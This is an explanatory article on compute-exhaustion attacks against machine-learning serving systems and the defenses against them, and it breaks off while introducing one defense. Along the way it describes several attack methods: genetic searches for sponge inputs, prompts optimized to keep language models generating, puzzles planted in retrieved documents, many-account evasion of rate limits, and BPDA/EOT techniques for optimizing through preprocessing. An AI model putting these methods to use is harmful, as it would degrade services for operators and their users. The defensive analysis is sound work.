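# Defenses against compute-exhaustion attacks on machine-learning serving

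## How an input can exhaust a serving system, and where a defense can act

A compute-exhaustion attack slows or stops a machine-learning service by making its models do extra work. Researchers also call it an efficiency, latency or sponge attack. The target can be any system that runs inputs through trained models on hardware of limited speed and returns a result that somebody is waiting for, such as a translation website, a chatbot or a roadside camera that reads license plates. The attacker sends inputs of ordinary size that take far more time or energy to process than other inputs. The answers may be correct, but they come late, and so do the answers to everyone else's requests.

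Operators have four main defenses: preprocessing inputs to disrupt whatever makes them compute-intensive, limiting or scheduling requests, bounding the queues inside the system, and training a classifier to refuse attack inputs. They can also cap the work a single request may trigger, which the other four defenses do not bound. Because these defenses act at different points and on different quantities, a comparison has to start from how the damage arises.

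Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, presented what they believed was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system. The attack works because two inputs of the same size can take a neural network very different amounts of time and energy to process. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each extra token adds work. Familiar text needs few tokens. "Athazagoraphobia" takes four, the same word with one typing error takes seven, and a jumble of letters and slashes of the same length takes sixteen.

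Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the worst inputs. They started from random sentences, measured the time or energy each one took, kept the tenth that used the most, recombined and mutated those, and repeated. The resulting sponge examples raised the latency and energy use of some language models about 30-fold. The same search worked on Microsoft's Azure translation service without any knowledge of its internals, where 50-character inputs raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. That 6,000-fold increase owes much to the short baseline, but six seconds is slow for 50 characters. On one language-understanding task, random 50-character strings used 13.5 times the energy of natural sentences, compared with 26.6 times for the optimized ones, so an attacker can get about half the effect without any search.

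### Why the content of an input sets its cost

Shumailov and colleagues raised the energy use of image classifiers by only 1–3%, and even that was on a simulated chip that skips multiplications by zero. The reason, as Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) point out in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, is that an ordinary dense network performs essentially the same number of multiplications for every input. An attacker therefore needs a part of the system where the amount of work depends on the input's content, as it does in object detectors, early-exit networks and text generators.

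An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes for every car or pedestrian in an image, and a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. NMS compares boxes in pairs, so once there are enough boxes to outweigh the fixed overhead, its running time grows roughly with the square of their number. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, exploited this on a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for use inside devices. They altered images slightly to make the detector confident about objects that were not there. The detector could propose at most 25,200 objects per image, and with the larger of the two models tested, more than 90% of the altered images produced over 20,000. Altered images took about 13 times as long to process as ordinary ones, which took about 16 milliseconds. In separate timing tests, increasing the number of boxes entering NMS raised its running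 time up to 20-fold, while the number that survived it changed the time by a factor of about two.

An early-exit network saves computation on easy inputs. It has extra classifiers partway through, and as soon as one is confident enough, the network returns that answer and skips the remaining layers. An attacker can force an input through every layer by keeping confidence low at every exit. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called DeepSloth that does this with perturbed images. In one test, the early layers ran on a small device and the rest in the cloud. The attack sent at least 96% of inputs to the cloud and raised average latency to about 11 milliseconds on each of two image collections. Latency had been 0.5 milliseconds on one collection and 7.4 on the other, so it rose 22-fold on the first but only 1.5-fold on the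 second. Fewer images in the second collection had exited early before the attack, so there was less saving to lose.

A language model writes one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the answer. Each token requires another step of computation, so an attacker can increase the computation by delaying the marker. Engorgio, another attack in the survey, uses prompts optimized to suppress it. When the attacker had full access to the model, answers ran about 2 to 13 times as long as normal and typically reached over 90% of the configured length limit. Prompts built on one model and reused on fine-tuned versions of it still produced answers 1.5 to 2.5 times the normal length. Building a prompt for one model took about 165 seconds on a single high-end GPU, and the attacker can then send it repeatedly. When an answer reaches the limit, the increase is mostly the ratio of that limit,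 which the operator sets, to the length of a normal answer. According to Gu and colleagues, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models in one check had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far above what translations usually need.

### From one expensive input to an overloaded system

A conventional denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests until its bandwidth or connections run out, and operators defend against it by limiting request rates and filtering traffic. A compute-exhaustion attack can pass those checks because it needs few requests and each one is well formed. Gu and colleagues compare it to older attacks on algorithms, such as choosing keys that all collide in a lookup table or a string that makes a pattern matcher extremely slow. Shumailov and colleagues pointed out early that rate limits alone do not protect the model, because an attacker can increase the work per request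 without raising the rate.

A short formula covers both kinds of attack. Let r be the number of requests arriving per second, w the work that an ordinary request causes, and C the work that the system can do per second. A fraction a of the requests, the attack share, are attack inputs. Each of them causes A times the ordinary work, and A is the amplification. The offered load is the work arriving per second divided by the work the system can do per second:

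offered load = r · w · [(1 − a) + a · A] / C

Above 1 the system is overloaded.

A service that can handle 100 ordinary requests a second and receives 50 has a load of 0.5. If 1% of those requests are attack inputs with an amplification of 1,000, the bracket becomes 0.99 + 10 = 10.99, and the load rises to about 5.5. The service still receives 50 requests a second, with one attack input every two seconds. An attacker using ordinary requests would have to send 500 a second to cause the same load.

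An attack can delay requests even after it stops. If the system queues every request it cannot process yet, each second of attack adds about four and a half seconds of unfinished work. A one-minute attack therefore leaves a backlog of about four and a half minutes of work, which takes about nine minutes to clear because new requests take up half the service's capacity.

The example depends on an amplification of 1,000, which is high. A service at half capacity reaches a load of 1 when a = 1/(A − 1). At A = 13, roughly what Chen and colleagues measured, one request in 12 has to be an attack. At A = 30 it is one in 29, and at A = 1,000 one in 999. So an attacker with a modest amplification needs a noticeable share of the traffic, and the attack begins to resemble flooding. Amplifications in the thousands do occur, as with the Azure translator's slowdown, measured in response time. *AESOP* (Li,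 Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on a system that chains several models. By steering inputs onto the branch that needs the most computation, it reached 2,407 times the ordinary number of operations, compared with 117 times for the best attack aimed at a single model. Papers report amplification in operations, seconds, joules, tokens or boxes, and none of these converts neatly into another, so A and C in the formula have to refer to the same resource.

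An attack can delay other requests even when the load is below 1. In the example, a single attack input occupies the whole system for ten seconds, during which 500 other requests arrive. Chen and colleagues write the total time of a request as its processing time plus its waiting time, and for ordinary users the waiting time grows.

Very little extra work can slow a service that is already close to capacity. Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack on systems in which a device answers the inputs it can classify confidently and sends the rest to a larger model in the cloud. By lowering the device's confidence, the attack raised the share of inputs sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9% on one such system, which increased cloud demand 2.16-fold with no additional requests. In simulations of a cloud service near capacity, the p99 latency of ordinary users (the response time that 99% of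 requests do not exceed) then rose between 2.26-fold and 12.8-fold, depending on the pattern of arrivals.

### The path of a request and the defenses along it

One example is a traffic camera modeled on one that Li and colleagues built for their tests, with an ordinary server's front end added. Each input is a video frame. An admission check accepts or refuses the frame, and a scheduler sets when it runs. A detector then finds the objects in the frame. Each object goes into a queue between models, and a routing rule sends cars to a license-plate reader and people to a face recognizer.

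Li and colleagues report that the plate reader takes about 332 billion operations per item and the face recognizer about 10 billion. A detector that reports 80 phantom cars sends 80 image crops to the plate reader. The total computation for a frame is therefore the sum, over the models it reaches, of the operations per item times the number of items the routing rule lets through. When the queue in front of a slow model fills up, the stage before it has to stop, however fast that stage is, and the models after it run out of work.

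| Point on the path | Defense | Effect on the load formula | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Preprocessing, such as blurring or added noise | Lowers A where it breaks the perturbation | r and a |
| Input | Trained filter | Lowers a | A of the attack inputs it misses |
| Admission | Rate limiter | Bounds r | a and A |
| Scheduler | Ordering requests by client or expected cost | Changes no term, only who waits | r, a and A |
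| Inside or between models | Cap on the items entering a stage or the results leaving it | Limits part of A | r, a and the work of other stages |
| Queue between models | Bounded queue that discards the overflow | Removes the part of A that would fall on later models | r, a and the work of earlier models |
| Routing | None of the four | None | Which branch the attack reaches |

The bounded queue limits how many items may wait. When it is full, the system can either make the previous stage wait, which loses no items but lowers throughput, or discard items. Discarding items reduces the load on later models, but the detector has already processed the frame, and the work it did to produce those items is wasted.

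The formula also shows how effective a defense must be. In the running example, a filter that catches nine in ten attack inputs cuts the load from 5.5 to about 1.0, as does a preprocessing step that reduces the amplification from 1,000 to 100. Either is a large improvement but leaves the service at the edge of overload. A rate limiter that ignores how much compute each request needs does worse, because holding the load at 1 would mean admitting 9 requests a second and refusing the other 41, nearly all of them legitimate. The operator could also buy hardware, but returning the load to 0.5 would take eleven times the original capacity.

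### What a defense costs, and against whom it works

Silent data loss occurs when a system discards work without alerting the user or operator that a result is missing. For example, a camera system that drops items from a full queue may keep up its frame rate while recording fewer cars, and its log won't show that any are missing. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a bounded queue restored throughput but lost 96.7% of the detections.

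Residual workload is the extra work, relative to clean traffic, that still runs after a defense has acted. The filter has a recall (the fraction of attack inputs it catches) of 90%, but it still leaves about as much extra work as the clean traffic causes.

A false positive is a legitimate input that a filter refuses as an attack. Because attacks are rare in most traffic, even a filter with a small error rate can refuse more legitimate inputs than attacks. If 1% of inputs are attacks, a filter that wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate inputs will refuse about five of them for every attack it blocks, even if it blocks every attack.

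All of these figures depend on how much the attacker knows. An oblivious attacker prepares inputs without accounting for the defense, while an adaptive attacker designs them to defeat a known defense, for instance by including the blurring step in the optimization so that the perturbation survives it. Gu and colleagues found no latency defense that had held up in a published test against an adaptive attacker. A good result against an oblivious attacker is therefore best read as an upper limit on the protection.

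### When a slow stage becomes a slow system

A large amplification in one stage need not slow the whole system by much. Suppose a stage normally takes a fraction f of the total latency, and an attack makes it A times slower. The other stages still take 1 − f of the old total, and the attacked stage now takes f · A. Together they give

end-to-end factor = 1 + f(A − 1)

Gu and colleagues offer this formula as a first approximation for stages that run one after another. It fits the results for SlowTrack, an attack on the camera systems of self-driving cars. SlowTrack made the tracking stage, which follows objects from frame to frame, about 454 times slower on average, and the whole camera system about 28 times slower. By the formula, tracking would take about 6% of the system's normal running time.

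Suppose an attack slows one stage by a factor of A, and that stage normally takes a fraction f of the system's total running time T. The system misses its deadline D once A exceeds 1 + (D/T − 1)/f. A system that normally uses half the time allowed can tolerate a sixfold slowdown in a stage that takes 20% of its running time, or a 21-fold slowdown in a stage that takes 5%.

Some attacks may never get that far, because the detector limits how many boxes it can propose. Gu and colleagues report that Monteuuis and colleagues re-evaluated four NMS attacks and concluded that no reachable number of boxes would exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds if NMS runs on a GPU. Monteuuis's group based this on timing curves for synthetic boxes and did not run every attack on every machine. Chen and colleagues' altered images took about 200 milliseconds each on their small board, which suggests that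 the result depends heavily on hardware and configuration. The re-evaluation also found that the attacks do not transfer between detector versions, so an attacker has to know exactly which version the target uses.

An attack can also succeed while raising end-to-end latency only modestly. One of Li and colleagues' test systems sends alerts from a smart home, and its last stage is a large language model. Their attack multiplied the number of operations by 870 but the latency by only 2.03, from 5.7 to 11.7 seconds. The language model accounted for most of the normal running time, and its work hardly grew because it read a structured summary of limited length. The operation count also seems to exclude the language model, since 3.25 billion operations per clean input is too few for one. If so, the 870-fold increase describes only the earlier stages. An operator who watches response times would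 see a moderate slowdown. If the earlier stages run on separate hardware, that hardware has its own capacity C, and the load formula applies to it separately.

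## Preprocessing inputs to weaken a perturbation

Many attacks on image models add a small perturbation to an ordinary picture. Preprocessing slightly changes every incoming picture before it reaches the model, which may destroy the perturbation while leaving the content recognizable. The operator doesn't have to detect attacks or retrain the model, and some transformations, such as JPEG compression, already run inside most cameras.

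Preprocessing could plausibly work because a perturbation's effect depends much more on its pattern than on its size. Thousands of tiny changes all push the model's output in the same direction. The attack in *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) sent nearly every picture down a system's compute-heavy path while changing each pixel by at most half a brightness level out of 255. Random changes of that size had almost no effect, and even random changes of 16 levels, 32 times as large, were less effective than the attack. A transformation that breaks up the pattern may therefore be enough, even if it doesn't erase the perturbation.

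### How each transformation changes a picture

JPEG compression cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted mixture of 64 fixed patterns, which range from flat gray to a fine checkerboard. The encoder divides each weight by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies that number by the step size. With a step size of 20, a weight of 47 becomes 40. If an attack raises the weight to 49, the result is still 40 and the change disappears. If the attack raises it to 51, the result is 60, so rounding has turned a change of 4 into a change of 20. Most small changes disappear because few weights lie close to a rounding boundary. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which remove more of the perturbation but also more of the image's detail.

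Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer brightness levels. A color channel normally has 256 levels. Reducing it to 5 bits leaves 32, spaced about eight original levels apart, so rounding usually removes a change of one or two levels, but a change of eight moves the pixel to the next value. At 7 bits, the levels are only two apart, so a change of eight remains almost intact.

Adding random noise to each pixel leaves the perturbation in place but slightly raises or lowers the model's confidence, which can be enough to undo the attack on an image that was pushed only just past a threshold. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3×3 block centered on it. This removes isolated bright or dark pixels and mostly preserves the edges of objects. The filter greatly weakens a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel, but not one that varies slowly across the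 image.

Resizing computes each new pixel from several old ones. This blurs fine detail and shifts the perturbation relative to the filters in the network's first layers, which respond to patterns of a particular size.

Diffusion purification goes further than any of these methods. It adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then reconstructs the picture in several steps with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Both the perturbation and the picture's fine details have little influence on the result, and the model may remove a small object or invent one. Each step also requires a pass through a large network, so purifying every image could easily use more computation than the attack would have.

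### Less work on average, with no maximum

None of these transformations caps the computation an image can cause. If enough of the perturbation survives, the detector still passes too many boxes to NMS, and the early-exit network still runs to its last layer.

In the running example, 1% of requests are attack inputs with an amplification of 1,000, and the load is about 5.5. Suppose preprocessing cuts the average amplification fivefold, to 200. The bracket in the load formula becomes 0.99 + 2 = 2.99, and the load falls to about 1.5. Preprocessing has removed most of the extra work, but the service is still overloaded, and its queue grows by about half a second of work every second.

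An average can also hide how the failures are distributed. A transformation that completely neutralizes four out of five attack inputs and does nothing to the fifth also cuts the average amplification about fivefold. In the example, one attack input arrives every two seconds, so one gets through unchanged every ten seconds. Each of these occupies the whole system for ten seconds, so they alone use up the service's entire capacity.

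### DefQ and the meaning of an early exit

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed *DefQ*, which they describe as the first defense against DeepSloth, the attack that keeps an early-exit network's confidence low at every exit. DefQ is a form of JPEG compression with step sizes chosen to counter this attack. To choose them, Qiu and colleagues compared the 64 pattern weights in each block of a sample of images before and after the attack. DeepSloth changed the weights of patterns of medium fineness most and those of the coarsest patterns least. They used the average ratios to compute a table of step sizes between 20 and 60. Cameras that compress their images already perform the other steps, so a new table should add almost no computation, although they did not measure this on a real device.

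DefQ was tested on 1,000 small photographs from a standard ten-class collection. In one of the networks, a VGG-16 with 14 early exits, most attacked images reached the final layer when undefended, but more than 85% left by the tenth exit when DefQ was used.

That figure overstates the defense's benefit in the system that Qiu and colleagues had in mind, where a device near the camera holds the first three exits and a remote server runs the rest. An image that leaves at the tenth exit has already gone to the server. Of the clean images, 55% left within the first three exits, compared with none of the attacked images without DefQ and 26% with it. With DefQ, the server still received 74% of the attacked images, compared with 45% of the clean ones. On a second network, the share leaving within the first three exits was 20% for clean images, zero under attack and 7% with DefQ, and on a third it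 was 53%, zero and 27%. DefQ restored between a third and a half of the early exits that the attack had removed.

DefQ did more for accuracy. DeepSloth also reduces accuracy, and on VGG-16 it left only 13% of answers correct. DefQ raised this to 72%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 82%. The other two networks lost two or three points on clean images. An operator who cares mainly about correct answers under attack might readily accept this small loss.

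Qiu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about DefQ. They argued that rounding would stop such an attacker, because standard attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Rounding makes that response zero almost everywhere. They mentioned that attackers have a way around this, and expected further countermeasures to address it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*, found that tests on multi-exit networks can also overestimate a defense if the attack always targets the same set of exits. They studied robustness in general, but a slowdown attacker could likewise concentrate on the exits that a defense restores.

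### Resizing and purifying images for object detectors

Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond PhantomSponges*, tested a defense against an NMS attack that adds one precomputed perturbation to every image. The defense stretches or shrinks the image's height after the attacker has added the perturbation. It does so by a random factor so that the attacker cannot prepare a perturbation for one particular size.

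Their largest reduction came on an attacked YOLOv5-large, a widely used detector. These are the averages, with the height in the last four rows given relative to the original:

| Image | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time | Total time | Original objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 125 | 1.1 ms | 17.8 ms | 100% |
| Attacked | 14,061 | 11.2 ms | 28.4 ms | 41.5% |
| Attacked, height 65–80% | 569 | 1.1 ms | 17.8 ms | 75.8% |
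| Attacked, height 80–95% | 3,882 | 1.8 ms | 18.8 ms | 70.2% |
| Attacked, height 105–120% | 8,393 | 3.3 ms | 20.5 ms | 49.8% |
| Attacked, height 120–135% | 7,147 | 3.1 ms | 19.9 ms | 47.0% |

Schoof and colleagues report that the defense cut NMS time by 90.18%, from 11.2 to 1.1 milliseconds. Total processing time fell by 37%, because NMS accounted for less than half of it even under attack. The attack had made the detector only 1.6 times slower, so the defense had little slowdown to reverse on this hardware.

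Shrinking the image worked much better than enlarging it, and most of the benefit must come from breaking the perturbation. The number of boxes entering NMS fell by 96%, whereas a shorter image alone would reduce it by about a third at most. Schoof and colleagues suspect that boxes overlap more in a smaller image, so NMS discards them sooner. That may save some time inside NMS, but it cannot explain why so few boxes entered it. More than four times as many boxes still reached NMS as on a clean image. They added no measurable time here because the fixed overhead of NMS dominates at such small counts, but they might on a slower processor.

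As the last column shows, resizing let the detector find 75.8% of the original objects, up from 41.5%, but it still missed about a quarter of them. Schoof and colleagues did not report how resizing affects clean images, so we can't tell how much of this loss comes from the attack and how much from the defense. Using a random resizing factor also does not rule out an attack prepared for a range of sizes, which they did not test.

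In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues re-evaluated four NMS attacks, found little practical danger from them, and reported three successful defenses. Two change the image, and the third caps the number of detections. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the attacked images left between 152 and 300 boxes after NMS, compared with about five for a clean image. The detector's output limit was 300, so some of the true counts may have been higher. PDM-Pure, a form of diffusion purification, reduced the count to four or five for all four attacks on three detectors. JPEG compression did the same for three of the attacks on one small detector, but it left 55 boxes under the Overload attack and did worse on a newer detector.

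These counts are of the boxes that came out of NMS, but Chen and colleagues found that NMS time depends mainly on how many go in. If ten thousand boxes were piled on five real cars, NMS would output only five boxes but still make many comparisons. The counts are still encouraging. NMS attacks usually spread phantom boxes apart so that NMS removes few of them, so if almost none come out, probably not many went in. But this only infers NMS time from the counts, which also leave out the time the purifier takes.

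### GateDrain's test against attackers who know the defense

GateDrain includes the test that the other studies lack. It targets a system with a small image classifier on a device and a large one in the cloud. The small model takes 1.3 milliseconds per image on a Jetson board, and the large one takes 27.4 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU. The small model assigns a probability to each of 100 classes. When the gap between the two highest probabilities is below 0.72, the system sends the image to the cloud.

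About 46% of clean images go to the large model in the cloud. The combined system is 89.8% accurate, compared with 90.8% for the large model alone and 74.3% for the small model alone. An attack input can cause at most one pass through the large model, compared with the usual average of 0.46, so it can increase cloud computation per input by a factor of at most about 2.2.

For each pixel, the attack computes whether a brighter or darker value would bring the top two probabilities closer together, then moves the pixel one brightness level in that direction. It repeats this 40 times, keeping every pixel within eight levels of its original value. Without a defense, 99.9% of the attacked images went to the cloud.

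Gu and colleagues then tried twelve preprocessing settings on the small model's inputs: JPEG compression at three quality levels, bit depths of 7, 6 and 5, three strengths of random noise, a median filter, random resizing with padding, and feature squeezing, which combines bit-depth reduction and median filtering. None requires training.

The defenses did little even against an oblivious attacker. Gu and colleagues report that the share of attacked images sent to the cloud ranged from 85.6% with JPEG at quality 50 to 91–93% with feature squeezing and random resizing. The best setting removed only about a quarter of the offloading the attack had added. Part of the reason may be the size of the perturbation. At eight levels per pixel, it is as large as the gap between adjacent values in a 5-bit image and several times larger than the noise added in preprocessing, which had a standard deviation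 of at most two levels.

The settings also affected ordinary users. Degrading an image makes the small model less accurate and less confident, so more clean images go to the cloud. The strongest settings reduced the small model's accuracy on clean images by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised clean offloading by up to 7.5 points. If a single setting combined the best protection with the largest rise in clean offloading, it would reduce offloading by 14.3 points on attacked images and increase it by 7.5 points on clean ones. Total cloud traffic would then fall only if attack inputs made up more than about a third of all requests. At an attack share of 1%, the defense would raise the share of all requests sent to the cloud from 46.8% to 54.1%.

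Gu and colleagues then repeated the attack with the transformation included in the optimization. Every adaptive attack sent at least 99.8% of images to the cloud. Two further runs with different random starting points agreed to within 0.2 percentage points.

### Why an attacker can optimize through a transformation

A useful transformation has to preserve the content that the model needs to classify the picture. The model responds to whatever is preserved, so an attacker can put the perturbation there. For example, JPEG removes faint, fine patterns and keeps coarse ones, so the attacker uses coarse patterns or makes the weights of a few patterns large enough to cross a rounding boundary. The attacker only has to find such a perturbation, and the usual obstacles are rounding and randomness.

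Rounding gives the optimizer no direction, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded image unchanged. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) works around this by running the real transformation when testing an image, but assuming it leaves the image unchanged when computing which way to move the pixels. The rounded image is close to the original, so a direction that lowers the model's confidence for one usually lowers it for the other. An error in a single step matters little, because the attacker takes many steps and checks each new image against the real defense.

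When the operator transforms inputs randomly, the attacker doesn't know which noise or size the operator will draw. But the attacker can draw several at random, compute the best direction for each, and follow the average. This technique, called expectation over transformation (EOT), favors perturbations that work for most draws, so an attacker can use it to prepare for a random resizing factor. Gu and colleagues used eight draws per step.

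Both techniques show that these defenses mainly hid the gradient from a simple optimizer and left the model as sensitive as before. Gu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about countermeasures of this type, despite the expectation in DefQ that they would survive. They did not test DefQ itself, whose step sizes differ from those of ordinary JPEG, so its resistance to an adaptive attack is unknown. But it uses the same kind of rounding, and there is no obvious reason it would do much better.

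The adaptive test favored the attacker by allowing a change of eight brightness levels, when half a level was enough to defeat the undefended system. Preprocessing might hold up better against an attacker limited to much smaller changes, but Gu and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test attacks that pass through a real lens, under real lighting, before reaching the model. They have some stake in the comparison because they propose an alternative defense, which limits what the cloud admits. However, the techniques they used are standard, and the results leave little room for interpretation.

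An attacker can also succeed without full knowledge of the model. One attack in GateDrain tries up to 30 random patterns on an image and stops when one causes the image to be sent to the cloud, which the attacker could recognize from the slower reply. This attack raised offloading to 88.5% on the undefended system. It treats the service as a black box, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the service transforms inputs, although preprocessing might lower the attack's success rate.

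Some attackers need no perturbation. Almost half of all clean images go to the cloud anyway, so an attacker who can choose which images to submit can pick from those. An attacker who cannot tell in advance which ones they are can draw eight images at random and have about a 99% chance of getting at least one. These are ordinary photographs that happen to be difficult, so they contain no perturbation for preprocessing to remove.

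### Retraining the detector

An operator who controls the model can change how it responds to attacked images through adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for object detectors in *Can't Slow Me Down*. They built the attacks around the detector's objectness score, its estimate of whether a box contains any object, and put extra emphasis on the background of the image during training. On a Jetson Orin NX board, the retrained detector processed 43 attacked frames a second, up from 13 before retraining. The new rate is fast enough for a camera that records 30 frames a second.

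Similar training has also helped early-exit networks. In one result listed in Gu and colleagues' survey, an attack delayed the average exit to layer 11.5, and adversarial training brought it back to between 6.1 and 6.4, about the same as for clean images. However, the training lowered accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points. DefQ restored fewer early exits but lowered accuracy by only two or three points. The two tests used different set-ups, so this comparison is at best a rough guide.

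The case for retraining is stronger in principle, because retraining reduces the model's sensitivity and does not depend on hiding a gradient. But it is a bigger commitment, and an operator who bought the model may be unable to retrain it. Qiu and colleagues designed DefQ for that situation. The survey found no test of either training method against an attacker who adapts to it. In the worst case, a retrained detector can still propose as many boxes as before, although an image that triggers them is harder to find.

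### Preprocessing text

The compute needed to process some text depends on its exact characters, much as the compute needed for an attacked image depends on its exact pixels. A spelling corrector would remove the extra tokens that a typo adds to a long word, and replacing rare symbols with common ones would shorten other inflated strings. The corrector would also damage names, program code and text in languages it does not support, where the unusual spelling is correct.

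Engorgio's prompts depend on exact wording too, since the attacker optimizes them to keep a language model from ending its answer. If the operator first used another model to paraphrase each prompt, the paraphrase might lose whatever suppressed the ending, as JPEG loses a fine pattern. An attacker who knew this could search for prompts that still work after paraphrasing. The search would probably be slow, because text changes in whole tokens and every trial would require running the paraphrasing model.

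Paraphrasing helps much less when the request itself requires heavy computation. A faithful paraphrase of a request to solve a long puzzle is still a request to solve it, so answering it takes about as much compute. In their survey, Gu and colleagues argue that defenses built for pixel noise don't work against such attacks, where the meaning of the query causes the heavy computation. They mention a report that a single harmless-looking prompt caused a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, to produce tens of thousands of tokens. An operator can remove a faint pattern from an image and keep the visible objects, but in a prompt, the sentence that causes the work may also be the one that has to be kept.

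Filtering the context is more likely to work when the compute-heavy text comes from a source other than the user. For example, an attacker can plant a puzzle in a web page or document that a chatbot may look up to answer a question. A filter that keeps only the passages relevant to the question could remove the puzzle before the main model reads it. The attacker could respond by making the puzzle look relevant, for example by presenting its solution as a step toward the answer. If the attacker is the user, the puzzle is the question itself, so the filter should keep it.

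Paraphrasing and context filtering also need a model that reads the whole text, which adds computation to every legitimate request. A paraphrasing model generates its output token by token, so without its own length limit it gives the attacker a second model to exhaust.

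## Limiting the rate of admitted requests

A rate limiter counts requests and refuses those above a set rate. Adaptive attackers defeated preprocessing by finding perturbations that survived it, but no perturbation can get an extra request past a rate limiter, because it ignores the content of the input. An attacker can still make each admitted request cause a lot of work, or spread requests across many accounts so that each account stays under its limit.

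### How a token bucket works

Many rate limiters use a token bucket, which holds up to B tokens and gains R tokens a second until it is full. Each request takes one token. When less than one token is left, the operator can refuse the request, delay it until a token is available, or let it through at low priority.

The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives an example with a bucket that holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds. The bucket starts full, and one packet arrives every millisecond. The first five packets pass, and the sixth fails because the bucket contains only two-thirds of a token. The stored tokens allow for irregular traffic. A client that has been idle can send four packets at once, which a strict rule of one packet every three milliseconds would forbid.

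The number of requests admitted in any period of t seconds is at most

B + R · t

A token bucket with capacity B and refill rate R admits at most B + R · t requests in a period of length t, because it holds at most B tokens when the period starts, gains at most R · t during it, and uses one for each admitted request. This limit depends mostly on B over a few seconds and almost entirely on R over an hour.

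A client that has used up its tokens cannot use capacity that other clients leave unused, so a token bucket may refuse legitimate requests while the hardware is idle. Operators can reduce these refusals by raising the bucket size B or the refill rate R, but this gives an attacker the same extra allowance.

### Why a limit on requests does not limit work

In the running example, one attack input takes up the whole system for 10 seconds, and ordinary requests use half the capacity. The other half needs 20 seconds to process one attack input, so the load stays below 1 only if attack inputs arrive less often than about once every 20 seconds.

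That is three requests a minute from all attackers combined. Few services could hold their customers to such a low rate. If the limit were ten requests a minute, a single client sending only attack inputs would raise the load from 0.5 to about 2.2. With B = 5, an attacker who has been idle can also use stored tokens to send five attack inputs at once, which creates 50 seconds of work. The service would need about 100 seconds to clear it, even if the attacker sent nothing more.

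To turn the limit on requests into a limit on work, the operator has to multiply it by the most work that any one request can cause:

work admitted in t seconds ≤ (B + R · t) · (largest work per request)

The token bucket limits only the rate of admitted requests. An operator can also deduct more than one token from the bucket for requests likely to need more compute, but the length of a prompt is a poor guide to the length of its answer.

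In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent ten attack prompts a minute to a small language-model server with four consumer GPUs. They describe this rate as a typical limit on commercial services. Each prompt caused about four minutes of computation, so about 40 were running at once before the earliest ones finished. After 80 prompts, or eight minutes, the server ran out of GPU memory and many requests failed or timed out. A large provider has far more hardware, so one client at this rate would not bring it down. But the test shows that a limit of ten requests a minute does little to restrict computation when each request can run for minutes.

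*ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports a similar test on a server with eight A100 GPUs that processed one request at a time. The attack prompts led a reasoning model to write very long chains of intermediate steps, up to a limit of about 32,000 tokens. They replaced ordinary requests, so the total number of requests stayed the same and a limiter that counted requests would have had no basis for refusing any. When attacks made up 1% of requests, they took up 20.7% of the computing time, and at 5% they took up 48.3%. At 10%, the server's rate of handling ordinary requests fell by about half, from 8.5 to 4.3 a minute.

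These shares of computing time correspond to an amplification of roughly 16 to 26 under the load formula. The ordinary requests in this test were short factual questions, which need little computation, so the amplification would be lower on a service whose customers often ask for long proofs or programs.

### One attacker with many identities

A limiter that gives each client a bucket must match each request to a client, which it can do by account, access key or network address. If it uses accounts, an attacker with a hundred accounts has a hundred buckets. Spreading requests over many identities in this way is called a Sybil attack.

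*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that, without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. The paper concerns peer-to-peer networks, which often have no such authority. A commercial service can act as its own authority by requiring a payment or proof of identity for each account. This makes each account more expensive for the attacker but does not limit how many the attacker can buy. *ReasoningBomb* assumes that attackers hold several subscriptions to get around per-account limits, but its experiments did not test this.

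Network addresses are easier to check than accounts, but they correspond poorly to individual people. If each address has its own limit, an attacker who controls many infected computers gets a separate limit for each address, while everyone at a university may have to share one.

In GateDrain, a small model on a device sends the images it cannot classify confidently to a large model in the cloud. Gu and colleagues gave each client a bucket that holds B = 5 tokens and refills at R = 0.69 tokens a second. They set R at 1.5 times the rate at which an ordinary client in their experiment sends images to the cloud, which is 0.46 a second. They chose five tokens because it was the smallest number that kept refusals of authenticated clients' images below 1.5% in normal traffic. With four, the limiter refused 2.8% of these images, because even a client with a low average rate sometimes sends several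 close together.

A single identity can have at most 5 + 0.69 · 60, or about 46, images admitted in one minute. Each identity has its own bucket, so 250 identities can have about 11,600 admitted. The cloud in the experiment can process only about 2,200 images a minute, less than a fifth of that.

A server can also make all unauthenticated clients share one token bucket. Gu and colleagues gave this bucket 20 tokens and a refill rate of 14.95 a second, so it admits at most 917 images in any minute, whether they come from one identity or 10,000. But legitimate clients then compete with the attacker for the same tokens.

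### How Bounded Escalation works

Gu and colleagues combined these buckets with rules about the cloud's queue in a defense called Bounded Escalation. It does not try to detect attacks. It sets different rules for authenticated clients, whose identity the operator has verified, and for everyone else:

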